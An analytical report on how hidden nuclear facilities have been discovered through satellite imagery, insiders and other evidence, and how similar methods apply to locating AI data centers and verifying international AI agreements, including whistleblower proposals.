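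The dispute over Parchin, an Iranian military complex, concerned much smaller objects. The IAEA suspected that Iran had tested weapon components in a building there before 2003. It asked for access in 2012, and Iran then spent years altering the site. In August 2015, weeks after the nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, a Bloomberg column reported that American intelligence had "high confidence" that Iran was cleaning up again, because satellite images showed bulldozers and heavy machinery. The Institute for Science and International Security published commercial images from July 12, 19 and 26. In the July 26 image, it identified two vehicles near the building, one of them "possibly" a bulldozer or steamroller.

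An opinion piece in Common Dreams argued that the two vehicles at Parchin were parked cars. Each was about 4 meters long, half the length of an earthmover elsewhere at the site. Cars had stood in almost the same places in May, and the piece's survey of images found some there on nearly every working day. This is convincing for the commercial images, and the two vehicles probably didn't deserve suspicion. But it doesn't settle what the American government saw in its own, sharper images, as the piece partly acknowledges. That September the IAEA finally obtained samples from the building. They contained a couple of particles of processed natural uranium, too few to prove anything but enough to justify suspicion of the building.

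Something similar happened in 2021 at Sanjarian, where documents from the nuclear archive record 136 explosive tests in seven months of 2002 and 2003. Across a dry riverbed from the site, the set of an Iranian television series included a covering over an excavation. Two analysts took the covering for concealment, and Fox News reported their finding. In *Just What is Going on at Sanjarian?* (Albright and Burkhard 2021), the Institute, which had supported the work, admitted that it had not checked the report properly. It also insisted that Sanjarian itself still needed an inspection, which is true but doesn't excuse the mistake. At both places, an earlier, well-founded suspicion made ordinary things nearby look sinister.

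Analysts also make the opposite error. In 1991, American planners left the Furat centrifuge site alone because they thought it was an ordinary factory. Such mistakes are probably undercounted, since they are noticed only if someone later discovers the plant.

The Institute was more careful about its next discovery. *Iran said racing to build underground facility between key nuclear sites* (Report, 2026) describes how the Institute used commercial images to find a new tunnel complex midway between Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan. The Institute said the complex's function was unclear and that "a nuclear purpose cannot be ruled out." That statement commits the Institute to so little that nobody will be able to call it wrong.

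### Is there a count?

The nearest thing to an error rate is a remark from February 2007, when a senior diplomat at the IAEA told the Los Angeles Times that nearly all the intelligence the agency had received since 2002 had turned out to be wrong. Other officials agreed that American tips about secret weapons sites in Iran had led to no significant discoveries. Inspectors had received a list of sites, visited some military ones and seen no sign of banned work.

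This is serious evidence, because these people had seen the tips and the results. But it can't be turned into a percentage, because they didn't say how many tips there were. An inspector who finds nothing at a military base may have had a false tip, arrived late, or gone to the wrong building. Relations with Washington were bad after the quarrel over Iraq, and the American government had opposed ElBaradei's reappointment. The period also leaves out the best-known American and British leads, on Natanz and Fordow.

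Some of the material the diplomats doubted has also gained credibility since. They distrusted documents from a laptop that American intelligence had obtained, partly because most were in English and not Persian. In 2011 the IAEA judged its information on Iran's past weapons work, which included those documents, to be credible overall. Critics still say the documents are forgeries.

Other claims may never be tested. On March 3, 2026, Israel announced that it had bombed a covert underground site on the eastern edge of Tehran after following nuclear scientists there. AFP's *Israel army says struck 'covert underground' nuclear site in Iran* (2026) reports that the military showed a map. For now, Israel is the only source for the claim, and the attack may have destroyed any evidence that could confirm or refute it.

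### Two reports, or one report twice?

When a single report is so unreliable, it is natural to wait for a second one. How much the second report helps depends on whether its source knows anything the first source didn't.

Suppose an analyst gives a suspicious compound a 5 percent chance of holding a secret plant, or odds of 1 to 19. A source then reports that there is a plant, and sources like him are five times as likely to report this about a real plant as about an ordinary compound. The odds become 5 to 19, or about 21 percent. A second report of the same quality, from someone with no connection to the first source, multiplies the odds by five again. They are now 25 to 19, or about 57 percent.

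But if the second source only heard the story from the first, he would have repeated it whether or not the plant existed. His report therefore adds no evidence, and the probability that the plant exists is still 21 percent. An analyst who treats the two reports as independent will arrive at a probability nearly three times as high.

Usually she can't be sure whether the second report is a copy. Suppose there is an even chance that it is, and that an independent source would report a real plant half the time and an imaginary one a tenth of the time, while a copier always repeats what he hears. The second report is then 0.75/0.55, or about 1.4, times as likely if the plant is real as if it is imaginary, and the estimate rises only to about 26 percent. The ratio would be 5 if the source were known to be independent, so an even chance of copying removes most of the second report's value.

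(A failed check works in the other direction. If undisturbed ground is nine times likelier at an ordinary compound than above a buried plant, finding it takes the analyst from 21 percent to under 3.)

Exile groups can easily produce several reports that seem independent but share one source. Their members have the same contacts at home, and may pass a rumor around until several people honestly believe they heard it from different sources. Governments may also give these groups information. When the Iranian exile group named its underground site in 2013, an analyst writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thought the information probably came from people connected to foreign intelligence agencies, which were already looking for Iranian construction. If so, an official who thought the group's press conference confirmed his own agency's intelligence was seeing the same information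 a second time.

An agency that shares an intelligence report hides its source, so the recipient can't tell whether two reports come from the same person. Germany sent Washington around a hundred reports from Curveball but kept the Americans away from him. When Powell told the Security Council about the mobile laboratories, he cited four sources. A presidential commission found in 2005 that virtually all the information had come from Curveball. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already labeled one of the other sources a fabricator, but the warning never reached the people writing Powell's speech.

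Figures can also become less accurate as people repeat them. In early 1991 there were reports that Iraq had 26 working centrifuges. According to the summaries in CNS, Israeli sources said their military intelligence had reported only that Iraq had made 26 outer casings. FAS found that the usual figures for the performance of Iran's centrifuges came "at best" from hearsay and at worst from publications citing one another.

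Analysts can sometimes tell from its mistakes that a report was copied from another. Independent witnesses tend to get different things wrong, so two reports with the same odd error probably have the same origin. The exile group's errors about Natanz in 2002 are therefore slight evidence that it did not get its information from American officials, who are not known to have made the same errors.

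## Does the record support the claim that images mostly confirm what insiders reveal?

The record only partly supports the claim. The strong version is that outsiders need an insider to tell them where to look. American analysts found Algeria's reactor without any known tip, which counts against that version. The weak version, that insiders explain what a building is for, fits Iraq, Al Kibar and Fordow but not every reactor, and remains disputed for Natanz. No one can reliably calculate what percentage of cases fit either version, because intelligence agencies still keep most of the evidence about their sources secret.

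### Who came first at each stage

In 1978 Argentina secretly began work on a gaseous diffusion plant near Pilcaniyeu, and only about a dozen people in the country knew of the whole project. According to *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* (Bollfrass, 2021), a study of Cold War intelligence assessments, a former Argentine official said that the nuclear attaché at the American embassy asked to inspect the site because of satellite images. The Argentines camouflaged everything for his visit, and he learned nothing. Argentina's president announced the plant in November 1983.

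In the table, "firm" means documents, physical evidence or undisputed public events support the entry. "Likely" means the best account is credible but could change if a secret source were revealed. "Disputed" means accounts conflict or the entry relies mostly on one person's recollection. A dash marks a stage that has no established first source or no bearing on who found the site.

| Site | Suspicion | Location | Identification | Proof | Public disclosure |
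|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, Iraq | Physicist at CERN, 1979 (disputed) | Reconnaissance images, early 1991 (likely) | Defector, mid-1991 (likely) | Inspectors' photographs, June 1991 (firm) | Press reports of the defector's account, June 1991 (likely) |
| Natanz, Iran | US watch on people in the Iranian and Pakistani programs, about 1991 (likely) | US images, about 2001, or a spy's photographs (disputed) | US images and purchasing data, by mid-2002 (disputed) | Inspectors, February 2003 (firm) | Exile group, August 2002 (firm) |
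| Al Kibar, Syria | Reports of North Korean dealings, 2001, source secret (firm) | US images, by fall 2006, after a lead to the region (likely) | Stolen photographs, by spring 2007 (firm) | Inspectors' samples, 2008 (likely); fuel, 2026 (firm) | Press reports after the bombing, 2007 (firm) |
| Fordow, Iran | Exposure of Natanz, 2002 (firm) | Satellite images, by 2007 (likely) | British agent, 2008 (likely) | Iran's letter to the IAEA, September 2009 (firm) | US, Britain and France, September 2009 (firm) |
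| Es Salam, Algeria | Satellite images, early 1991 (likely) | Satellite images, early 1991 (likely) | Satellite images, early 1991 (likely) | — | Leaks to the Washington Times, spring 1991 (firm) |
| Dimona, Israel | U-2 images, 1958 (disputed) | U-2 images, 1958 (disputed) | Several people and ground photographs, late 1960 (firm) | — | — |
| Vastrap test site, South Africa | Officer spying for Moscow, before 1977 (likely) | Soviet satellite or the same officer, 1977 (disputed) | Soviet satellite or the same officer, 1977 (disputed) | — | — |
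| Yongbyon reactor, North Korea | Satellite images, by 1984 (likely) | Satellite images, by 1984 (likely) | Satellite images, 1984 (likely) | Inspectors' plutonium samples, by 1993 (firm) | — |
| Second Khushab reactor, Pakistan | First reactor already known (firm) | US source secret | US source secret | — | Commercial images, 2006 (firm) |
| Pilcaniyeu, Argentina | — | Satellite images, about 1981 (disputed) | Argentina's announcement, 1983 (likely) | IAEA visit after the announcement (firm) | Argentina's president, November 1983 (firm) |

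Fordow stretches the word "location", because analysts were watching the tunnels without suspecting that they had anything to do with enrichment.

### Testing the two versions

An image is the earliest known source, or a leading candidate, for the location of nine of the ten sites. No insider is firmly known to have singled out any of them first. But six of the sites are in the table because images seem to have played an early part, so nine out of ten can't be read as a success rate. A list built around places like Turquzabad or Lavizan-Shian might give a quite different proportion.

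Even when analysts see a site before an insider explains it, they may have had help finding it. This remains possible for Al Kibar and Tarmiya. Es Salam is still the clearest counterexample to the strong version of the claim that images mostly confirm what insiders reveal.

Secret insiders may have pointed to some of the nine sites before the images did, but the claim that outsiders always need an insider requires one at every site. If the chance of a secret insider were 80 percent at each site, and independent across sites, the probability of one at all nine would be 0.8⁹, or about 13 percent. The expected number would still be about seven. So even a very suspicious reader should doubt that outsiders always need an insider, but could reasonably believe that they usually have one.

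The record better supports the weak version of the claim, that human sources tend to come before overhead images. A defector came first in Iraq, stolen photographs at Al Kibar, and an agent at Fordow. At Dimona, American officials reached a firm conclusion only after several people had talked. Overhead images came first at Es Salam and Yongbyon. Natanz could be counted either way, because a spy may have helped the American analysts who suspected enrichment there.

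The type of plant predicts these results less well than the physics suggests. Of the five reactors, analysts recognized two from images, people or stolen photographs provided the decisive evidence for two more, and the source for Khushab is secret. Of the four enrichment plants, insiders revealed two first, the first source for Natanz is disputed, and Argentina itself announced the fourth, Pilcaniyeu. A diffusion plant like Pilcaniyeu should be easy to recognize, but it produced no enriched uranium until 1986, so in 1981 it probably gave off little heat, much like Tarmiya before the war.

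The word "confirm" also fits the record poorly. The evidence in the proof column came from inspectors or the government's own admission, never from an overhead image. Overhead images helped confirm the stolen photographs of Al Kibar but did not satisfy a skeptic like Abushady.

### Evidence that is neither an image nor an insider

Much of what starts an investigation comes from neither images nor human sources. Lewis pointed out in Arms Control Wonk that official American reports from before August 2002 already accused Iran of using its civilian program to justify acquiring technology suited to making weapon material. The passage he quotes gives a reason for suspicion but does not identify a specific building. In the Al Kibar case, intercepted communications contributed alongside images and human sources. Hayden said in the speech reproduced by Arms Control Wonk that his analysts "were never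 completely dependent on any single channel".

An intelligence service can miss a secret plant even when it has access to messages or trade. West Germany had unusually close ties to Argentina's nuclear sector and, according to Bollfrass, could in theory read Argentine naval and diplomatic communications. Yet when its intelligence service assessed Argentina's nuclear work in July 1985, it didn't mention the enrichment plant, which Argentina had announced 20 months earlier.

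Bollfrass's findings on trade are mixed. In the 2021 study, he concluded that nuclear cooperation had given West Germany deep insight into its partners' capabilities. But in an earlier article for Good Authority, a political science site, he reported that intelligence agencies were typically less accurate about programs that imported heavily. Perhaps a supplier learns a lot about what it sells but much less about what the customer buys elsewhere or builds itself.

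Inspectors usually collect particle samples late, because they have to be inside a plant or right next to it. The particles reportedly taken from released Western hostages in Iraq are an exception, since they suggested the presence of calutrons before any inspector arrived.

These other kinds of evidence matter mostly at the first stage, where they often raise the original suspicion, and at the fourth, where samples can provide proof. Location and identification depend mainly on images and human sources.

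### How secrecy changes the answer

Anyone filling in the table in 2010 would have credited images with identifying Fordow. It became one of the best cases for the weak version of the claim only in 2023, when the press reported the British agent's story. More corrections of this kind are likely, because governments protect their agents.

The record can instead be biased against imagery in older cases, when overhead photography was itself a closely held secret. That may be why the 1961 American review of Dimona left out the U-2.

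Official silence also lets other people take the credit. American officials didn't want to say how they knew about Natanz, and Lewis thinks this helped sustain the story that the exile group had discovered it. Similarly, *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking* (Sokolski, 2018) reports that American agencies' efforts to protect their sources on Pakistan's A. Q. Khan complicated the early public discussion of his activities.

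Agencies also make generous claims for themselves. In November 1985 the CIA wrote that it had known about Pilcaniyeu since 1981, but its earlier assessments had not mentioned the plant. Bollfrass suggests that the Americans may have found and visited the place without working out what it was for. Even people with no credit to claim tend to name a single discoverer. Within weeks of Iraq's admission, the energy researcher Amory Lovins wrote in a letter, RMI's *Lessons from Iraq* (1991), that only a wartime defector had exposed the program. Wartime images and the inspectors' photographs had also helped expose it.

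The table omits sites that nobody has found. Ecologists estimate how many fish they haven't caught based on how often two independent searches catch the same ones. If images had found 10 secret sites and insiders 8, with 6 on both lists, this method would give an estimated total of 10 × 8 / 6, or about 13. Twelve of those would already be known, so about one would still be hidden.

But analysts often photograph a place because of an insider's tip. If that happened at three of the six shared sites, analysts found only 7 sites independently through images, and the overlap falls to 3. The estimate then rises to 7 × 8 / 3, or nearly 19, which leaves almost seven sites hidden. Outsiders rarely know which pictures followed a tip, so they can't tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

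The surviving evidence also comes disproportionately from American files. Richelson's *Spying on the Bomb* is a history of how the United States watched other countries' nuclear programs. The Publishers Weekly review of the book describes abundant technology, few human sources and repeated surprises, and the London Review of Books review calls the American approach "spying without spies". A country with many satellites and few agents will find more sites with satellites, but that doesn't show what a different mix might have achieved. Israel identified Al Kibar, and Britain identified Fordow.

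### What the systematic studies count

Researchers have scored intelligence on nuclear programs more systematically, but they have mostly assessed whether analysts correctly judged a country's intentions or progress, not how its nuclear sites were discovered.

Two studies of nuclear intelligence estimates reached conflicting results. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper, examined 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It found that the United States had overestimated programs much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right, mainly for policy reasons. Bollfrass compared declassified estimates from several countries and reached nearly the opposite conclusion in Good Authority. By his count, American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, and since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as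 overestimates.

The online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation* helps explain the disagreement. It covers 199 American assessments, from 1957 to 1966, of whether countries sought nuclear weapons or would do so. An assessment counts as correct if analysts gave better than even odds to something that happened, or worse than even odds to something that didn't. On this measure, accuracy rose from 49 percent in 1957–58 to 87 percent in 1960–66. False alarms made up 18 of the 22 errors in the first period but only 8 of the 21 in the second. Whether analysts seem alarmist therefore depends partly on the years a researcher chooses, and probably also on whether the researcher scores each estimate separately or gives a whole national program a single grade.

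The appendix also includes a rare test of one type of source. It provides fairly good evidence that the Corona photographic satellites, which the United States introduced in mid-1959, just before accuracy jumped, didn't produce the overall improvement. Much of the improvement was in assessments of Japan and of American allies in Europe, while Corona was photographing nuclear programs in China, India, Israel, Taiwan and North Korea. Analysts had assessed only two of those five countries both before and after 1958, and their accuracy improved for China and fell for Israel. The test has little bearing on whether satellites can find a hidden plant, because the assessments were about intentions, which photographs reveal poorly.

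In a 2021 study of American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, Bollfrass tried a broader test of whether agencies that could collect more information made better judgments. Better-informed analysts described facilities more accurately, but more information about intentions didn't reliably improve their judgments of those intentions. He could test this only indirectly, because researchers have no access to the exact information analysts had. That would also make it hard to separate the contribution of agents from that of images.

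India surprised the United States with a nuclear test in 1974, and more human sources would not necessarily have prevented the surprise. A review of Richelson's book in the Los Angeles Times (2006) says the American post-mortems blamed a shortage of such sources and poor communication among analysts. But in a passage Bollfrass quotes, the post-mortem also says that analysts had given "scant attention" to a few reports that pointed to India's intentions. Intelligence collectors had each assumed that someone else would get the hard evidence.

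Sokolski puts more of the blame on policymakers. His two-year project drew on more than 50 current and former officials and academics and produced eight case histories, including Pakistan, Libya and Taiwan. Historians wrote the cases from open sources, and officials who had been directly involved then criticized the drafts. The project found that a lack of timely intelligence was rarely the reason governments failed to act against a nuclear program. The intelligence officers who took part had an obvious interest in that conclusion, although policymakers took part too.

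Sokolski doesn't count cases by type of source, but he lists the early construction at Al Kibar and South Africa's preparation of its test site among the developments that American intelligence missed. Images may have located both places first, so each site can count as a success or a failure for imagery, depending on whose images they were and how early they were needed.

The Defense Science Board's *Assessment of Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Technologies* (2014), written by a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that technology designed for checking treaties was inadequate for finding small or new programs. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon study finds agencies ill-equipped to detect emerging nuclear nations*, the panel said that the abilities needed to find undeclared facilities are "either inadequate, or more often, do not exist". The panel formally stopped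 gathering information in October 2011, before much of the growth in commercial imagery. It recommended combining many indirect signs, which is closer to how analysts worked on Al Kibar than to choosing between images and insiders.

*Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021), an interim report from the National Academies, covers inspectors' tools such as seals, cameras and swipe samples. The committee postponed discussion of the government's own satellites and of detection without the inspected state's cooperation to its final report, so the interim report is not enough to judge how images compare with human sources.

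## How are AI data centers found today?

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses large numbers of specialized chips for training or running AI models. Researchers usually learn of one from a company announcement, a news report or a permit, and then use satellite images to measure it. The images are fairly good evidence of how far construction has progressed and how much power a site can use. They are much weaker evidence of whether an unfamiliar building is an AI data center, and they can't show which model the chips are training.

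No treaty requires states to declare AI data centers to inspectors. But governments may one day agree to limit AI development, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance. Each country would first need to know where the other keeps its chips.

### From a news report to a power estimate

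Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, publishes a map of large AI data centers. In late November 2026 it covered 96 sites, most of them in the United States. Together the sites could draw 19.6 gigawatts (GW), of which 15.1 GW was for computing equipment and the rest for cooling and other overheads. New York City's peak demand is 11 GW.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news stories, other databases and social media posts as sources of leads. For example, the researchers learned about Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. After reading that some were in Madison County, they searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings that could be data centers. The buildings matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

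Three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units, which look like boxes with fans on top, stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators form a row beside it, and a nearby substation connects it to the grid. Air quality permits also help identify American data centers, which normally need one because their diesel generators pollute the air. The permit lists the number and size of the generators.

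To estimate power, the researchers count the cooling units and use a statistical model to work out how much heat each can remove, based on features such as the number and width of its fans. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling capacity indicates how much computing equipment the site can support:

computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

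The model includes an overhead to correct for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit listed the water flow through the towers as 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW by standard industry conversions.

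Epoch AI warns that the real cooling capacity can be as much as twice or as little as half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. In practice, its estimates have been closer, between 77 and 118 percent of the reference figures it could find. But it had adjusted the model partly to fit those figures, so its errors at new sites may be larger.

Confusing types of cooling equipment can cause a much bigger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which they recognized was unrealistic for the building's size. They might not have noticed a smaller error of the same kind.

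Epoch AI estimates that by December 3, 2026 its map covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. In November 2025 it reported 15 percent, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The world total comes from chip sales, so the researchers know roughly how much capacity is missing from the map but not where it is. They expect to miss some sites too obscure to appear in news, rumors or databases, and many sites below 100 MW, which could add up to a significant amount of capacity. They also deliberately give priority to large sites and mostly leave out sites that opened before 2024.

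### Do images find the sites or check them?

So far, researchers have mostly used images to check sites they already knew about. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) began with addresses from commercial vendors, then used aerial and satellite images to confirm that each address fell on a building that could reasonably be a large data center. Cleanview, which tracks data center projects, traced equipment through air quality permits and other records and used satellite images to see whether construction had begun.

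News reports identified Madison County and the data center's owner, and the researchers then found the buildings in overhead images. The search for Al Kibar also began with a lead that pointed to a region.

The researchers came closer to an unprompted discovery in New Albany, Ohio. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center, they found Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about. But they were searching a business park where they expected to find a data center. Analysts found new reactors at Pakistan's Khushab complex in a similar way, by watching a place they already knew.

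Researchers disagree about whether satellite images alone are enough to find AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argued in November 2025 that large data centers can be found because their massive chillers are hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concluded that satellite images are not well suited to identifying data centers from scratch, because the buildings may be too generic to recognize unless their locations are already known. Chillers may well be obvious to someone already looking at the right building but of little help in choosing which of many thousands of buildings to look at.

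Most owners announce their data centers, so the mapping projects had little reason to search without leads, and their results don't show whether analysts could find sites that way. A fair test would give analysts a region and no other information, then count both the data centers they found and the factories they wrongly flagged. The Federation of American Scientists considers automated detection of data centers mostly conceptual for now.

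### Ajman: checking a company's announcements

The Federation of American Scientists' study is mainly about how well images can verify what companies say. Its author had contributed to Epoch AI's map, so the study is not an independent test of the method used for the map.

In October 2024 Khazna, a large data center builder in the Middle East, announced a 100 MW AI data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The study compares Khazna's announcements with eight images taken between May 2024 and November 2025. Six came from Google Earth, and two came from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, whose images are free but have pixels ten meters wide.

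Khazna's announcement on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground was accurate. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows disturbed earth inside the outline of the site. On April 21, 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and one from August 22 shows the steel only nearing completion. The main remaining doubt, which the study acknowledges, is that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

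The images also showed that work on the roof was apparently still going on in November, although Khazna had originally planned to open in the third quarter of 2025. But Khazna had already changed that plan. The April statement that exaggerated progress on the steel gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase, which the study describes as much more realistic.

None of this required anyone to discover the site. The earliest image, from five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards near a power station and a housing development. An analyst who came across it at the time would have had no particular reason to connect the site with AI.

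### Colossus: substations and gas turbines

The study's other case is Colossus, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that the AI company xAI built to hold 200,000 chips. Using an Airbus satellite image from October 19, 2025, the author identified the main hall, the cooling equipment and three substations. The local utility had published the locations and capacities of two substations, one of 8 MW and one of 150 MW. The third was about the same size as the 150 MW substation, so the author inferred that it could supply about as much power.

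In May 2025, the utility announced that xAI would receive an additional 150 MW, which supports this inference. But the announcement came five months before the image, so the case is weak evidence that an analyst could have worked out the capacity without the utility's help. Estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, which is consistent with the published capacity of 300 MW but too broad to replace it.

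Images were more useful for counting gas turbines. According to the study, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs taken from an airplane in spring 2025 showed 35. Someone had commissioned the flight to count them, so they presumably already had a suspicion. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. The October satellite image shows 12, which is within the 15 permanent turbines xAI was allowed by then.

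That finding applies only to the original Colossus site. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that satellite images showed nearly 60 turbines across xAI's two sites.

At both Ajman and Memphis, some important questions remained unanswered. Satellite images can't show the number or type of chips in a finished hall, or how fast the cooling fans are turning. An analyst may also be unsure whether a nearby substation serves the data center.

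### Chinese campuses in 2026

AI data centers are harder to find in China than in Ohio or Tennessee, because outsiders have fewer local permits and company records to work with. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart based on Epoch AI's data, shows 86 sites, of which only three are in China. Globaia attributes this to the limits of open sources and warns that the low count doesn't show where companies are building.

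One of the most detailed Chinese cases is a Huawei campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows its construction from October 2023, when land clearing began after an official ceremony. Colored smears on the cooling fans were part of the researchers' evidence that buildings were running. The smears appear because a satellite records different colors at slightly different moments while the blades move. The researchers also saw water vapor above some of the towers.

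According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI estimated that four buildings could support 286 MW based on their cooling equipment, 304 MW based on the substation, and 230 MW based on the backup generators. These estimates are close enough to be good evidence that the power method can work in China.

The researchers still relied on other sources for much of the rest. They estimated the types of chips from Huawei's sales. Because images can't show whether the racks are full, they used a reported occupancy rate of about 76 percent. To estimate when one building opened, they started from a local government's notice that construction was complete and allowed three months for installing servers.

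Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* also uses images to date the construction of a campus in Ulanqab, another city in Inner Mongolia. The data center operator VNET had publicly announced the campus. The images showed when roofs and chillers were installed, but they didn't help establish whose chips were inside, and Epoch AI calls ByteDance's role as chip owner and user "speculative".

Some of the best information about Galaxy, a nearby campus, came from people who went inside. The research firm SemiAnalysis visited in September 2026 and described the campus's power and cooling systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*. Galaxy has no conventional central chiller plant, which might make its power harder to estimate from above.

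People and a job advertisement provided the first known leads to a data center that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek is reportedly planning in Ulanqab. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* attributes the report of a roughly 1 GW site to Bloomberg's sources and notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed it. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) adds that DeepSeek had advertised for a data center engineer to work in the city.

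These cases show that outsiders can measure large sites in a less open country, but they do not test whether outsiders can find concealed ones. Huawei and VNET announced their campuses, and Chinese state media celebrated Galaxy's opening. CNN's reporters saw company names on the fronts of data centers in Ulanqab, according to Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*.

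A state that wanted to hide an AI data center would try to suppress the announcements and public records that most leads come from, and might disguise what is visible from above. Epoch AI's success with advertised sites is therefore a poor guide to its chances of finding a hidden one.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that satellite or aerial images, including infrared ones, could help identify hidden AI data centers, especially if inspectors can visit suspect sites. That seems reasonable, but nobody has publicly demonstrated that it works against a state trying to hide a data center.

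### AI data center, ordinary data center or factory?

Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and analysts may confuse data centers with other industrial buildings. They would rather track the chips. Their view of images is probably too pessimistic for the largest new campuses, but more convincing for smaller sites.

At Horinger, Epoch AI found cooling capacity typical of AI in two of the campus's three zones. Large AI data centers also use far more power per square meter than a centrifuge plant. Ajman's planned 100 MW over 100,000 square meters is 1,000 watts per square meter, about six times the figure Kemp and his co-authors gave for centrifuges.

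Cooling equipment isn't always easy to see, though. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

Smaller sites have many more lookalikes. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) calculates that a facility with the computing power of 10,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips draws about 10 MW. It cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above that level, which is probably an undercount. A facility a tenth that size uses about as much power as a large hospital or a refrigerated warehouse. A power reading may help analysts notice an odd building, but it can't show that the building is used for AI.

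Even with a list of known data centers, a researcher may struggle to tell which are used for AI. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) trained a statistical model on the few sites with public evidence of AI use. The model's inputs include how much power each rack uses and whether the site has liquid cooling, both of which are often hard to determine from overhead imagery. Because owners disclose little, the researchers did not assume that every unlabeled site was non-AI.

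An analyst who has identified an AI data center must still estimate how much computing it can do. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates that a site in Hebei province can supply 169 MW to its computing equipment, almost the same as Epoch AI's estimate of 170 MW for Horinger. But Epoch AI puts Zhangbei's computing capacity at the equivalent of 32,000 H100s and Horinger's at 81,000, because it believes the two sites use different chips. An analyst who measured a site's electrical power exactly but guessed the wrong chip could therefore misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of 2.5.

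Nothing visible from outside a data center shows whether its chips are training a model or answering users' questions, or which model they are training. Epoch AI says it sometimes doesn't know who uses a site, even after analyzing the site perfectly, because contracts between AI companies and data center owners are often secret.

The closest nuclear parallel is Fordow, whose tunnels analysts long mistook for military storage. They could similarly mistake an AI data center for an ordinary one. Fordow's equipment gave inspectors clues to the plant's purpose, but the chips in an AI data center could run a permitted chatbot one day and train a prohibited model the next, without any change to the building or the machines.

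## Could insiders reveal a hidden AI facility?

Insiders could reveal facts about a hidden AI data center that no satellite can show, such as which model its chips are training. It is much less certain that anyone would do so in time. Thousands of people worked on Iraq's nuclear program for years before any defector is known to have described the calutrons. Proposals for AI agreements therefore include measures to make it safer and easier for insiders to talk.

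### What the proposals ask of insiders

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) count whistleblowers among the methods a government can use without the suspected country's permission. They recommend legal protection designed for the technology sector, payment for information that proves correct, anonymous reporting channels, job protection and cooperation between countries. Their precedent for payment is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) scheme, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money received $83 million, a fifth of the bank's settlement. This is good evidence that money helps to expose a company in a country with working courts, but little evidence that it would help to expose a military project in a police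 state.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives insiders a larger role. It describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, and three of them depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. Satellite images are only a supplement, partly because a state could put a data center underground or underwater.

A state could also monitor its employees' computers and block their messages. The paper therefore suggests that the state regularly send employees to an office the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so whistleblowers wouldn't give themselves away by staying longer. Inspectors could also ask employees to check their employer's declarations. An engineer who suspects nothing may still notice that a declaration lists only half the chips she installed.

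*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers want to halt work toward AI that far surpasses humans. The treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to be in a monitored facility. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, follow their employment and place auditors in high-risk organizations. But a researcher's own government could oversee the interview, which would discourage the researcher from admitting to secret work.

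The draft gives whistleblowers a larger role, calling people who provide evidence "a key source of information". It protects employees, contractors, suppliers, officials and their families, cancels secrecy agreements that stop them from reporting, and offers asylum and safe travel. Scher and his co-authors make payment optional because it might look like paying citizens to betray their countries. They note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no comparable protection. Their precedents for asylum include a 1949 American law that allowed in up to 100 defectors a year, with their families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to Soviet scientists. These laws gave informants somewhere to go, but they don't show how many people would come forward.

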